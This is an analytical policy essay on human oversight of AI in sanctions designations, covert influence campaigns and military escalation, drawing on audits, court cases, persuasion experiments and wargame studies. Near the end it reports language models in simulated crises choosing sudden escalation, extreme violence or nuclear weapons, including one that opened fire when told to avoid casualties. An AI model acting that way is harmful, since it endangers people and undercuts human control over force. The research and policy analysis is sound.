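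The Treasury Office of Inspector General examined 81 decisions from 2017 and 2018, 44 of which led to designations. Eight of the 44 memoranda lacked a section chief's signature, and three case files had no evidence of legal review. Managers said that officials short of time might have approved some files orally or by email. The auditors found no evidence that OFAC had designated anyone without formal approval, so these were failures of record-keeping. But when an approval isn't recorded, nobody can find out later what the approver had read.

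A more reassuring figure from the audit is that, excluding 12 requests for removal, 25 of the remaining 69 cases ended without a designation. Cases can lapse for reasons unrelated to the evidence, but if nobody could refuse a designation, fewer cases would probably end without one.

OFAC can ease a designation after publishing it by issuing licences. A general licence permits a type of transaction for everyone, while a specific licence permits a particular transaction for one applicant. In April 2018 OFAC designated seven Russian oligarchs and 12 of their companies, including the aluminium producer Rusal. Aluminium prices jumped, and European manufacturers worried about their supplies. OFAC issued general licences that let customers keep trading for a time, extended them repeatedly, and took Rusal off the list in January 2019 after its main owner gave up control. The licences allowed officials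 to correct a decision whose effects they had evidently underestimated.

In its current campaign against Iran, OFAC has been much stricter. It has suspended several general licences, though it still issues short-term ones for winding down business with newly listed firms. The Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 OFAC announced a presumption of denial for applications to do business that the Iran sanctions forbid. Software could sort the applications and find the urgent ones. But if it also drafted the replies, it would normally draft refusals because of this presumption, and an applicant with an unusual case would depend on an official noticing it.

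A listed person can petition for removal by arguing that the original basis was insufficient or that circumstances have changed. OFAC opened an online portal on 29 June 2026 where petitioners can file and request some of the information behind their listing, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. AI could organise the documents and compare them with the old file, but an official has to judge whether the changes they describe are real.

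### What is known about AI in the sanctions office

The privacy assessment of March 2026 covers the systems that carry a case from the evidence package to final approval. The form lists five kinds of AI, including any system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", but Treasury ticked "None of the above". The U.S. Treasury Department (2026) had given the same answer in January. It also stated that it does not use the personal information in these systems for data mining, as American law defines the term. Treasury evidently regards the public search tool for the sanctions list, which matches names by spelling and sound, as ordinary software rather than AI.

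The answer is clear but covers only these systems. OFAC's main case system holds unclassified work, but investigators also use classified intelligence and commercial databases. An investigator could receive a name from an AI tool elsewhere in the government and open a case in a system that contains no AI.

In *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, Malik (2025) lists "current and planned" uses of AI, including models that help the department find suspicious patterns in financial transactions, such as signs of sanctions evasion. He does not name OFAC or mention the choice of targets. He also describes a pilot of an AI chat tool for staff in several fields, including law and policy, but it is unknown whether any of them use it on designation files.

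The U.S. Treasury Department also keeps an inventory of its AI uses, which it describes as comprehensive and regularly audited. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* discusses the published version mainly for the sixty Internal Revenue Service uses it lists. The published version omits classified uses, so even if it had no entry for sanctions targeting, that would not show that Treasury doesn't use AI for this purpose.

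The closest thing to a documented use of AI in designations is software for tracing cryptocurrency. GovConWire's *Treasury Seeks Info on Online Blockchain Transaction Tracking Tools* describes a request from OFAC's targeting office for tools that group accounts by their likely owner. GovConWire does not call the tools AI, but they infer ownership from patterns. The office wanted output that would meet the legal requirements for evidence in designations, so it was prepared to use these inferences as evidence. The inferences can be wrong. For example, the software may assume that one person controls two accounts that pay jointly into a transaction, when strangers have in fact pooled their payments to avoid being traced. The office sensibly wanted more than one platform so that it could check who was behind an account.

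These documents don't establish whether AI proposes or ranks targets for OFAC. According to the White House speech of January 2025, the office was still using computer systems developed in the 1970s, so those systems are unlikely to contain a sophisticated targeting model. Treasury could settle the question by stating whether any tool, including classified and commercial ones, suggests names to investigators or supplies exhibits for their files.

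### More names than people can check

The volume of sanctions work is the strongest reason to expect more use of AI in it. New US listings rose from 880 in 2017 to more than 3,000 in 2024, or from three or four names per working day to about twelve, according to Treasury figures in Reuters' *US removing 76 names from sanctions blacklist*. The missing signatures date from the earlier period, when there were fewer listings.

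The Iran campaign opened on 24 August 2026 with nearly 60 designations in one day. OFAC announced further rounds on at least eight dates by 1 October. They covered banks, a cryptocurrency exchange and 27 airlines. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *OFAC Expands Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) reports that they also covered arms procurement networks and firms in the car and rail industries. At this pace, many files reached the same few senior officials within weeks. That does not prove anyone was careless, since OFAC may have prepared the files over months.

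Removals have been much slower. In May 2026 OFAC took 76 names off the list, including 39 dead people, 14 vessels no longer in operation and 13 defunct companies. It later removed another 84 and cleared up 18 cases of the same person or property being listed more than once. AI would be well suited to finding dead people and duplicates on the list, because an analyst can quickly check each suggestion and a wrong one does little harm.

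Finding new targets is a harder job, and the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a ministry wants to search 200,000 trading firms, of which 1,000 are evading sanctions. Its software catches 90% of the evaders and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent firms. This sounds accurate. It produces 900 correct flags, but 2% of 199,000 innocent firms is 3,980, so only 18% of all the flags are right. The general formula, where *b* is the share of firms that are evaders, *c* the share of evaders caught and *f* the share of innocent firms flagged, is:

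share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Because *b* is so small here, the result depends much more on *f* than on *c*.

| Software | Correct flags | False flags | Share right | Hours to review, at six per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 900 | 3,980 | 18% | 29,280 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 2% | 990 | 3,980 | 20% | 29,820 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 900 | 995 | 47% | 11,370 |
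| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 2% | 500 | 3,980 | 11% | 26,880 |

The software is still very useful for helping the ministry decide which files to investigate. An analyst will find an evader in nearly one in five flagged files, compared with one in 200 files chosen at random. But a flag alone is far from enough to justify a listing.

The main difficulty is reviewers' time. Reviewing 4,880 flagged files at six hours each would take about 29,000 hours, or a year's work for some 17 people. A ministry with five reviewers could spend less than two hours on each file in that year. If haste and automation bias led them to approve one in five of the false flags, they would put forward 796 innocent firms alongside at most 900 evaders.

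A second system could help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would also flag 810 of the evaders and only 80 of the innocent firms that the first system flagged, so 91% of the firms flagged by both would be evaders. Two systems that read the same faulty company register will not reach this figure, because they will share the mistakes that come from the register.

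Evaders will also adapt. RUSI's *Beware the Robots* points out that investigators often catch networks of shell companies through human slips, such as overlapping details, and that AI could create hundreds of companies without such slips. AI could also forge shipping documents that agree with one another. If such methods cut the catch rate to 50%, as in the table's last row, the ministry finds fewer evaders, but its reviewers have almost as much to read.

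### The harm to civilians

An official who sanctions the right firm may still do more harm than good. The clearest case is Iraq, which the UN placed under a near-total trade ban from 1990. Gordon (2025), in *Economic Sanctions*, describes how the 1991 war destroyed much of the country's infrastructure, sanctions then prevented its repair for twelve years, and malnutrition, cholera and typhoid spread.

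Governments responded by developing "targeted" sanctions, which were supposed to harm leaders and spare everyone else. Gordon argues that many still harm whole populations because they target entire industries. UN sanctions on North Korea cut its permitted imports of refined fuel from 4.5 million barrels a year to half a million, which affected farming and food distribution. They also blocked exports from the textile industry, which employs many women.

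Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot made the largest recent estimate of the total harm in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2025). They compared death rates with and without sanctions across 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, and used several statistical methods to separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of the troubles that led to them. They estimated that sanctions imposed without UN authority were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (margin of error 368,000 to 761,000). Death rates rose most among children under five, by roughly 9%. The effect was strongest for American and economic sanctions, and they found no statistical evidence of an effect for UN sanctions.

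Governments impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble. A country with a civil war, a collapsing currency and a corrupt government would probably have seen more deaths even without them, and no statistical method removes that problem completely. The margin of error covers chance variation in the data but not the possibility that the method is wrong. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that people often conflate the effects of sanctions on Venezuela with the failures of its government, and that scholars still dispute how to measure those effects. Weisbrot has long criticised American sanctions, which is a reason to check his assumptions but not to dismiss the result.

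The finding on UN sanctions is particularly doubtful. Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier studied 98 poorer countries in *Sanctioned to Death?* (2021) and found nearly the opposite. They estimated that UN sanctions shortened life expectancy by more than a year and American ones by about half a year. Both studies show that sanctions can kill people on a large scale, but their results differ on which sanctions do. An official cannot use either study to predict the effect of adding one more company to a list, and a model trained on the same data could not predict it either, however precise its forecast looked.

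Some of the harm from sanctions comes from decisions made by banks rather than officials. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions, and other banks noticed. Imagine a bank that earns $500 a year from a medical charity working in a sanctioned country. If the bank sees a one in 10,000 chance that the account will lead to a $20 million fine, its expected loss is $2,000, so it closes the account, even though the charity's work is legal and may be licensed. This is known as over-compliance, and it partly explains why food and medicine often don't arrive even when sanctions exempt them.

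On 5 October 2026, OFAC told foreign banks that it could target them at any time, without notice, if they dealt with sanctioned Iranian banks. Lawyers quoted in National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions* advise companies to screen every party to a transaction. OFAC's warning may well cut off money for weapons, but it also gives banks a reason to refuse anyone with an Iranian connection.

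This harm is hard to measure because it leaves few records. American banks must report payments they block or reject under sanctions law, but a bank that turns away a lawful customer out of caution presumably has nothing to report. An AI system that estimated the effects of sanctions from official data would therefore miss much of this harm. Officials have to learn about these refusals by asking charities, importers and hospitals.

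### Whether a score can count as a reason

In the European Union, a member state or the EU's foreign policy chief proposes a sanctions listing, and all 27 governments must agree to it in the Council. The Council must give the listed person a statement of reasons, and that person can challenge the listing in the EU's courts. Listings lapse unless the governments renew them, usually every six or twelve months.

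Legal challenges by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, did much to shape the duty to give reasons. A UN committee listed him in 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without telling him why. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, holding that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the committee's reasons and kept him on the list. He won again in 2013, when the court ruled that the authorities must show that their reasons are well founded, and that at least one reason must be specific and rest on a solid factual basis. It found one of the allegations against Kadi too vague and the others unsupported by evidence.

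A model's score alone would almost certainly fail this test. A shipowner accused of carrying Iranian oil in March can produce a logbook that places his ship elsewhere. If the Council instead told him that software had calculated a 93% chance that he was an evader, he would have no specific allegation to rebut. The figure would also be based largely on other firms' behaviour.

If software raises a shipowner's score because of a payment, and an official confirms the payment in the bank record, the payment can be a reason for the listing. She must then be willing to list the shipowner because of the payment alone. If she would not have done so without the 93% score, the statement of reasons omits her real reason, and a court cannot examine it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender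 relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when a sanctions official relies heavily on a score, although no EU court appears to have ruled on such a case.

A sound reason for sanctioning a firm does not show that the choice of target was fair. If the software examined only firms from one region, every listing might rest on good evidence while equally guilty firms elsewhere escaped sanctions. A court that hears one shipowner's case will not see this bias, so officials have to check for it across all the listings.

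These protections are also weaker in practice. Chatham House observes that the EU relies heavily on intelligence and often cannot give much public evidence for its listings. American courts defer heavily to OFAC on national security, and a listed person may struggle to see the evidence against them. When a court is unlikely to test the reasons for a listing, the official who signs it may be the last person to test them.

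### The decisions to reserve

In sanctions, a person should decide the aim, the acceptable cost to civilians, each listing, each exemption and when to stop.

A minister should decide the aim of sanctions first, because nobody can judge the rest of the decision without it. Chatham House counted 858 sanctions imposed between 1950 and 2023 to promote human rights or democracy or to destabilise a regime. It recorded 436 as successes, but the governments that imposed the sanctions had judged the results themselves. A model trained on those results would learn to predict when governments claim success. The minister should therefore write down what the target is supposed to do and what would show that it had done it.

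The minister should decide how much civilian hardship is acceptable before she sees any ranking of options, because a small change in the weight the software gives to hardship can reverse the order. For the port company in the ministry's memo, she might decide that food and medicine must keep moving through the port, and that a month of unpaid wages for the dockworkers would trigger a review. Software can monitor food prices and shipping and report when they cross her limits. She may still choose to accept a high level of hardship, as governments have done over the war in Ukraine.

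Before each listing, a named official must open the main exhibits and confirm that they concern the right person. If there are more files than officials can read, the ministry should list fewer names or hire more reviewers, not let reviewers approve names in batches. This rule will give some evaders longer to move their money, so a short freeze with a fixed end date may be justified in a few urgent cases.

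Officials should also decide the exemptions, though they need not do it one transaction at a time. A single general licence for medical supplies spares thousands of applicants a wait. For individual applications, software can put the urgent ones first, but a person should read every application before the office refuses it.

Ending sanctions is the decision governments most easily avoid, because a listing with no end date continues if nobody acts. Janet Yellen, Treasury secretary under President Biden, planned regular reviews of American sanctions, but Chatham House reports that the plan was not carried through. The EU's expiry dates force a decision, though the Council has renewed more than two thousand Russia-related listings at once, and 27 governments can hardly have reconsidered each name. Software could identify listings where something has changed, such as a sale of shares or a resignation,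 so that officials can focus on those. They should also check a random sample of the rest, in case the software has missed someone who no longer belongs on the list.

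## Human decisions in influence operations

Approval inside the government is often the only check on a covert influence message. Someone who reads a post from a fake account posing as a neighbour usually does not know that a government wrote it, so she will not complain or go to court. A company put on a sanctions list, by contrast, learns of it and can object. American law has separate approval routes for covert action and for secret military messaging, with different officials making the decision in each.

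### Who approves an American operation

Under American law, a covert action is a U.S. government attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its own role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve each one in a written "finding". The finding must state that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and it must name every agency that plays a significant part. In an emergency, a record of the president's decision can take the place of the finding for up to 48 hours. Except in such emergencies, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened.

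The president must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees of Congress before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders, and he may delay the notice if he later explains why. The statute does not give the committees a vote on the action. It does forbid covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. The ban depends on intent, so it does not cover a message written for readers in Manila that someone in California happens to read.

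The rules are looser for secret military information operations. These need no presidential finding because the definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, and Congress declared in December 2019 that they count as traditional military activities. The provision, in a note to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, lets the president or the defence secretary authorise them, including in places where there is no fighting. Lawfare described it as extending the model Congress had already built for military cyber operations. Each quarter, the defence secretary must brief the armed services and appropriations committees on the military's operations in the previous one.

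The U.S. military calls most of its messaging to foreign audiences military information support operations. The general or admiral in charge of a combatant command, such as the one for the Middle East, approves the plan. Since 2022 the U.S. Code has required the Pentagon to notify the same committees in writing within 48 hours after a new plan takes effect. The notice must describe the plan's objectives, audience, methods, staff, cost and expected duration.

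Congress therefore usually hears about a covert action before it starts and about a military campaign after it has started. That difference matters more when AI writes the messages, because a campaign that sends 50,000 messages a day could send 100,000 before the notice is due. These provisions do not mention AI or require anyone to read a message before it goes out.

### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

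The US military ran a campaign from spring 2020 to mid-2021 that shows how badly this system can fail even when people make all the decisions. Reuters reported in 2024, in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, that fake accounts posing as Filipinos told readers that Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines were worthless or dangerous. It found at least 300 such accounts on X. The Chinese vaccine Sinovac, which the World Health Organization approved, was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year. A parallel campaign told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied.

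Jonathan Braga, the general who led US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors for the campaign. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. In the past, the Pentagon needed an embassy's approval to run peacetime psychological operations in the country where it was based, so their opposition might have stopped the campaign. But in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the diplomats when they acted against China or Russia. Reuters does not say who gave the campaign final approval.

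The harm the campaign did is hard to measure. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, but many had distrusted vaccines since a controversy over a dengue vaccine in 2016, and many distrusted China. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them.

The people in charge had authority, time and a good understanding of what their accounts were posting, so they broadly met the conditions for a decisive judgement. They still made a bad decision, because they did not consider the people it would harm. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," a senior officer involved told Reuters. The diplomats' view was closer to that perspective, but they had lost the power to refuse.

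Stopping the campaign was also difficult. Facebook warned the Pentagon about the accounts in the summer of 2020, and the Pentagon promised to stop its Covid propaganda but didn't. The Biden White House ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021. Some of those messages continued through April, and other deceptive ones about Covid continued into the summer.

An internal review found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. The Pentagon then withdrew parts of Esper's order, told commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. These changes are sensible, but working closely with diplomats does not require getting their consent. In February 2024 the main contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence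 services.

### What governments are doing with AI

US Special Operations Command wants software to do much more of this work. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included AI agents, programs that pursue a task with little instruction, to "increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would read what people post online, reply in line with the campaign's objectives and "suppress dissenting arguments". They would also study individuals who tried to discredit the campaign and write messages aimed at them.

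A spokesman told The Intercept that the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI require human oversight and decision-making, but he did not say which decisions people would make. According to the command's wish list, the system is needed because people are too slow to influence an online audience in real time. That is hard to reconcile with having people approve what the system writes. The wish list is not evidence that the command has bought or used anything on it.

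The Pentagon's more recent campaigns appear to rely on advertising. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) links seven news sites to the Pentagon through shared code and through General Dynamics, which buys advertisements for them. Their accounts on X drew more than 67 million views, apparently through paid promotion. At least one site used an AI-generated newsreader. Two of the sites, which The Intercept found first, carry a notice of US government funding that does not mention the military. DiResta could not establish who approves the content.

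Public evidence about China and Russia is more limited. The Intercept cites reports in *The New York Times* about GoLaxy, a Chinese system that can scan social media and write tailored propaganda. It has reportedly been used in campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Part of this account relies on private claims by the company, which has a reason to exaggerate because it sells the software. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that Russia had used AI to automate its influence operations and that the program was "not very good".

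AI developers also publish reports on how people misuse their models. In May 2024 OpenAI described Iranian, Chinese and Russian attempts to use its tools for covert influence and found that none had been particularly successful. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial influence service had used its model Claude to run about a hundred fake accounts and to decide when they should comment, like or share, which people used to decide. Anthropic did not confirm that any state was behind the service. These reports cover only what a developer can see on its own systems, so they would miss a government that runs an open model on its own computers.

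### How persuasion affects accuracy

Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, has led the largest experiments on whether AI can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Each participant rated a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The models moved opinion by about nine points relative to a control group.

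The researchers also tuned some models to be more persuasive. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open models from Meta, this moved opinion by another 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

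Instructions could reduce accuracy much more. The most persuasive instruction was to rely on facts and evidence. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations that persuaded people most, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, while the average was 16%.

The models seem to persuade by making many checkable claims, and the ones that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. This does not mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it said more false things but became no more persuasive. Training models on examples of successful conversations made them more accurate without a clear change in persuasion.

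The reward model ranked replies only by how far they would change someone's mind. Accuracy counted for nothing, so its tradeoff weight was zero, although nobody had decided that it should be. An official could set a different weight by ranking replies on

*p* − *we*

where *p* is the predicted change in opinion, *e* is the number of false claims and *w* is the weight on each one. Suppose one reply would move a reader by ten points with two false claims, and another would move her by nine points with none. The false reply wins whenever *w* is below half a point. Few ministers would want to sign a document that says how much persuasion justifies a lie. They would do better to set accuracy as a limit, so that the software discards any reply with a claim that nobody has approved.

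Later experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues, with bonuses for persuading people. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI also increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points.

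A foreign ministry should expect weaker results than these. The participants in the comparison with debaters were paid, and half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Few people would spend that long on a stranger's post. AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey five to ten months later.

The participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied. If readers can't catch false claims, the people running the campaign need to catch them.

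A ministry that slows its AI software until people can check the output may lose much of what made the software attractive. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the speed of a human writer and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

### Reviewing 50,000 messages a day

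If the campaign in the ministry's memo sent 50,000 messages a day and reviewers spent 30 seconds on each, the review would take about 417 hours a day. That would require 52 people on eight-hour shifts, each approving or rejecting 960 messages. Thirty seconds is enough to read a short post, but not to check whether it is true. The AI's replies in the comparison with debaters averaged 294 words, which takes most people more than a minute to read.

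Reviewers could instead read a random sample of 500 messages. If a share *r* of all messages breaks the rules, the chance that the sample contains no breach is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.6%. So if the reviewers find no breach, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is no higher than about 0.6%, and up to 300 messages a day could still break the rules.

| Review | Hours a day | Reviewers | Breaches a day that a clean result could still allow |
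|---|---|---|---|
| Every message, five minutes each | 4,167 | 521 | Only those the reviewers miss |
| Every message, 30 seconds each | 417 | 52 | Only those the reviewers miss, probably many |
| Sample of 5,000, 30 seconds each | 42 | 5 or 6 | About 30 |
| Sample of 500, 30 seconds each | 4 | 1 | About 300 |

The figures for samples hold only if a reviewer recognises every breach she reads. If she misses half, the ceiling for the sample of 500 rises to about 600 messages a day.

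A random sample can also miss a serious breach that affects few people. If the software sends 200 false messages to one coastal town, a sample of 500 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them. The ministry should therefore take a separate sample for each audience. It should also hold each day's messages until the reviewers have finished, so that they can catch breaches before the messages go out.

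Reviewers who judge one message at a time could approve a misleading campaign even if they judged every message correctly. DiResta checked 42 articles from a site aimed at Latin America and found only one major factual error. But about 70% of the articles she recovered from the site mentioned China, and none seemed to portray its role in the region favourably. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital nearby. The murder and the delay were both real, but the connection was tenuous. Somebody has to read the campaign as a whole and ask what a person who saw only these messages would come to believe.

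### What officials should approve

Having a person approve each message works for a small campaign, such as a dozen broadcasts under the government's own name. In a larger campaign, reviewers end up approving messages without really judging them, so their review adds little. The value of review also depends on who does it. The people who ran the vaccine campaign would presumably have approved its posts, because the posts said what they wanted to say.

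An official can instead approve limits before the campaign starts, as in the ministry's messaging step. She should set the campaign's purpose, its end date and whether it must disclose who is speaking, as well as the audience and the permitted claims. The Pentagon's notice to Congress already covers purpose, audience and duration, but it does not have to list the permitted claims, which were the problem in the vaccine campaign.

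Limits fail when they are vague. Braga's original aim was to explain where Covid came from and to encourage doubts about vaccines that were still untested. A contractor could easily read that as permission to call the vaccines fake. The official should therefore approve each specific claim, with the evidence for it, and the software should have no authority to add others. Someone outside the campaign who will live with its effects, such as the ambassador, should be able to refuse approval. The software should stop automatically on the end date, because an order to stop may not be enough.

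A government can also forbid some uses outright, which spares reviewers from judging them and removes the temptation to make exceptions under pressure. Such bans are hard to word. A ban on invented people would not cover a site that publishes true stories under a vague notice of government funding, while a ban on anything that hides its author could stop a local journalist from using a false name for her safety. Outsiders would also find any ban hard to enforce because the operations are secret.

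These methods work best together. A ban should come first, limits should apply to whatever is still allowed, and a person should read individual messages where a mistake could do especially serious harm, for example if they concern a disease or accuse a named individual.

### Whether to ban covert deception

Some people would ban covert deception no matter who approves it. The people targeted did not elect the official who approves a campaign and cannot remove her, so democratic authority gives her little right to deceive them. They may also act on what they read, and a Filipino who refused a vaccine could have died as a result. Health experts told Reuters that the anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines also risked weakening trust in vaccines generally, including the American ones that arrived later.

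Deception has often been ineffective as well. In 2022 DiResta and other researchers exposed well over a hundred fake accounts linked to the Pentagon and found that almost nobody had engaged with them. The exposure embarrassed the Pentagon, and according to DiResta, officials there worried that fake personas damaged American credibility even when the information was true. Plummer, who would put AI-driven deception in his prohibited tier, calls restraint a strategic wager that giving up some methods protects a more lasting advantage.

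The usual argument for using AI in influence operations is that rivals already do. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, told The Intercept that China and Russia run large AI-enabled influence campaigns and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. He may well be right about the scale, because a government that has to answer thousands of false posts a day will need software to find them and help draft replies. But those replies can be true and carry the government's name. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that a tool bought for defence can be used in exactly the same way as the adversary's.

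The experiments weaken the case for spreading false information. If models persuade by supplying a lot of information, and false information works no better than true, a government loses little persuasive power by sticking to the truth. However, the experiments did not test how readers respond when they learn that the information comes from a foreign government. Readers might dismiss accurate information because of its source, and an official could then argue for hiding the source while keeping the content true. Reasonable people will disagree about whether this weaker form of deception is acceptable.

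A ban should also leave room for deceiving enemy soldiers. Andrew Lohn, a former official on the National Security Council, told The Intercept that he would not worry much if foreign troops wrongly expected a raid on Wednesday rather than Tuesday. Armies have always misled one another about such things, and the lie is aimed at people taking part in the fighting. The case for a ban is strongest when a government tells civilians something false that they might rely on for their health, safety or vote.

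## Human decisions in military escalation

Sanctions and messaging campaigns usually leave a government days or weeks to notice a mistake. A military move can bring an armed response within minutes, and each side then treats the other's response as a new reason to act. When the coastal battery aims its radar at the ministry's frigate, the government has to work out, before anyone gives an order, whether an attack is coming, what the neighbour intends, what its own options are, and how the neighbour would react.

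*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes how AI could help with tasks ranging from spotting enemy vehicles in an image, which junior staff do now, to predicting scenarios and recommending courses of action, which is work for senior analysts. A mistake made early spoils whatever follows. For example, even an excellent plan for repelling an attack is dangerous if there is no attack.

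### Warning of an attack

Software can monitor more radar screens, satellite images and intercepted messages than any watch officer, and it does not get tired. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that AI might resolve conflicting signals faster, which would leave leaders more time to think.

Software that has only sensor data may not detect that the data are false. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer in live use, and the computer falsely reported a Soviet attack. Lin thinks that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the simulated attack as real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. That depends on the design, since engineers could have connected the system to independent evidence, but only if they had anticipated the problem.

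As with software that flags sanctions evaders, how far an alarm can be trusted depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every thousand nights without an attack. If the chance of an attack tonight was one in 10,000, an alarm raises it to about 9%. If the chance was one in 100, because the two countries' forces are already facing each other, the same alarm raises it to about 91%. The starting figure comes from a political judgement about the neighbour, not from sensors, and a frightened government will probably set it too high.

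A named officer should decide whether to treat an alarm as an attack, and she needs some evidence that has not passed through the software that raised it. If the system reports a probability, she should also know what prior assumptions about the neighbouring state went into it.

### Reading the rival's intent

The battery's crew may be preparing to fire, warning the frigate to leave, or afraid of it. AI can translate their radio traffic, count how often they have aimed at passing ships, and check whether the neighbour has moved fuel and ammunition to the coast. This is useful evidence about the crew's intent, but it is not conclusive.

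Lin considers it risky to use AI to judge intent because there is usually no clear truth to test its judgements against. Engineers can check whether software found a truck in a photograph, but they rarely learn what a foreign general was thinking. The training data are also uneven. Sarah Logan, a contributor to Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, points out that language models are trained mostly on online text, much of it in English. A model's information about a neighbouring country may therefore come mainly from what foreigners have written about it.

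In the same collection, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes stress "security dilemma sensibility", a leader's openness to the possibility that her rival is acting out of fear and that her own actions helped cause that fear. The battery may have switched on its radar because a foreign frigate appeared off the coast. An analyst who asks software only about the threat from the battery could easily miss this, because the question leaves out the frigate.

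Someone who knows the neighbour well, such as the ambassador or a senior analyst, should write the judgement of intent and include at least one innocent explanation. The government should also ask the neighbour directly. The neighbour may lie, but a telephone call, unlike analysis, can change what it intends to do.

### Options and forecasts

Under pressure, staff tend to offer a minister the plans they already have. AI could draft others within minutes and check whether each is practical. It might suggest moving the frigate thirty kilometres out to sea, beyond the battery's range but close enough to protect merchant ships. It could also estimate how the neighbour would react to each option.

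When AI lists options, it may include only those that serve the goal stated in the prompt. If an aide asks how to protect a frigate from a neighbouring country's battery, the software may never suggest bringing the ship home. AI forecasts are also hard to check, because a government can try only one option. If it fires and the neighbour retaliates, nobody finds out whether the neighbour would have backed down had the frigate withdrawn.

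A forecast also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a model estimates that firing on the battery has a 70% chance of making the neighbour back down and a 30% chance of starting a war, while withdrawing has a 2% chance of war but leaves merchant ships unprotected. Even if every figure is right, the minister has to weigh the ships' protection against the extra risk of war. She should see the forecast for the worst plausible reaction as well as the most likely one, and she should decide when the list of options is complete.

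### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the evidence on how AI might behave at these stages comes from simulations with language models. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

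Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the decisions of AI models and national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Lamparth wrote in Carnegie Council's *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (2024) that the models and experts agreed on many decisions. But when instructed to avoid casualties on its own side, one model became more likely to open fire, which turned a standoff into a battle.

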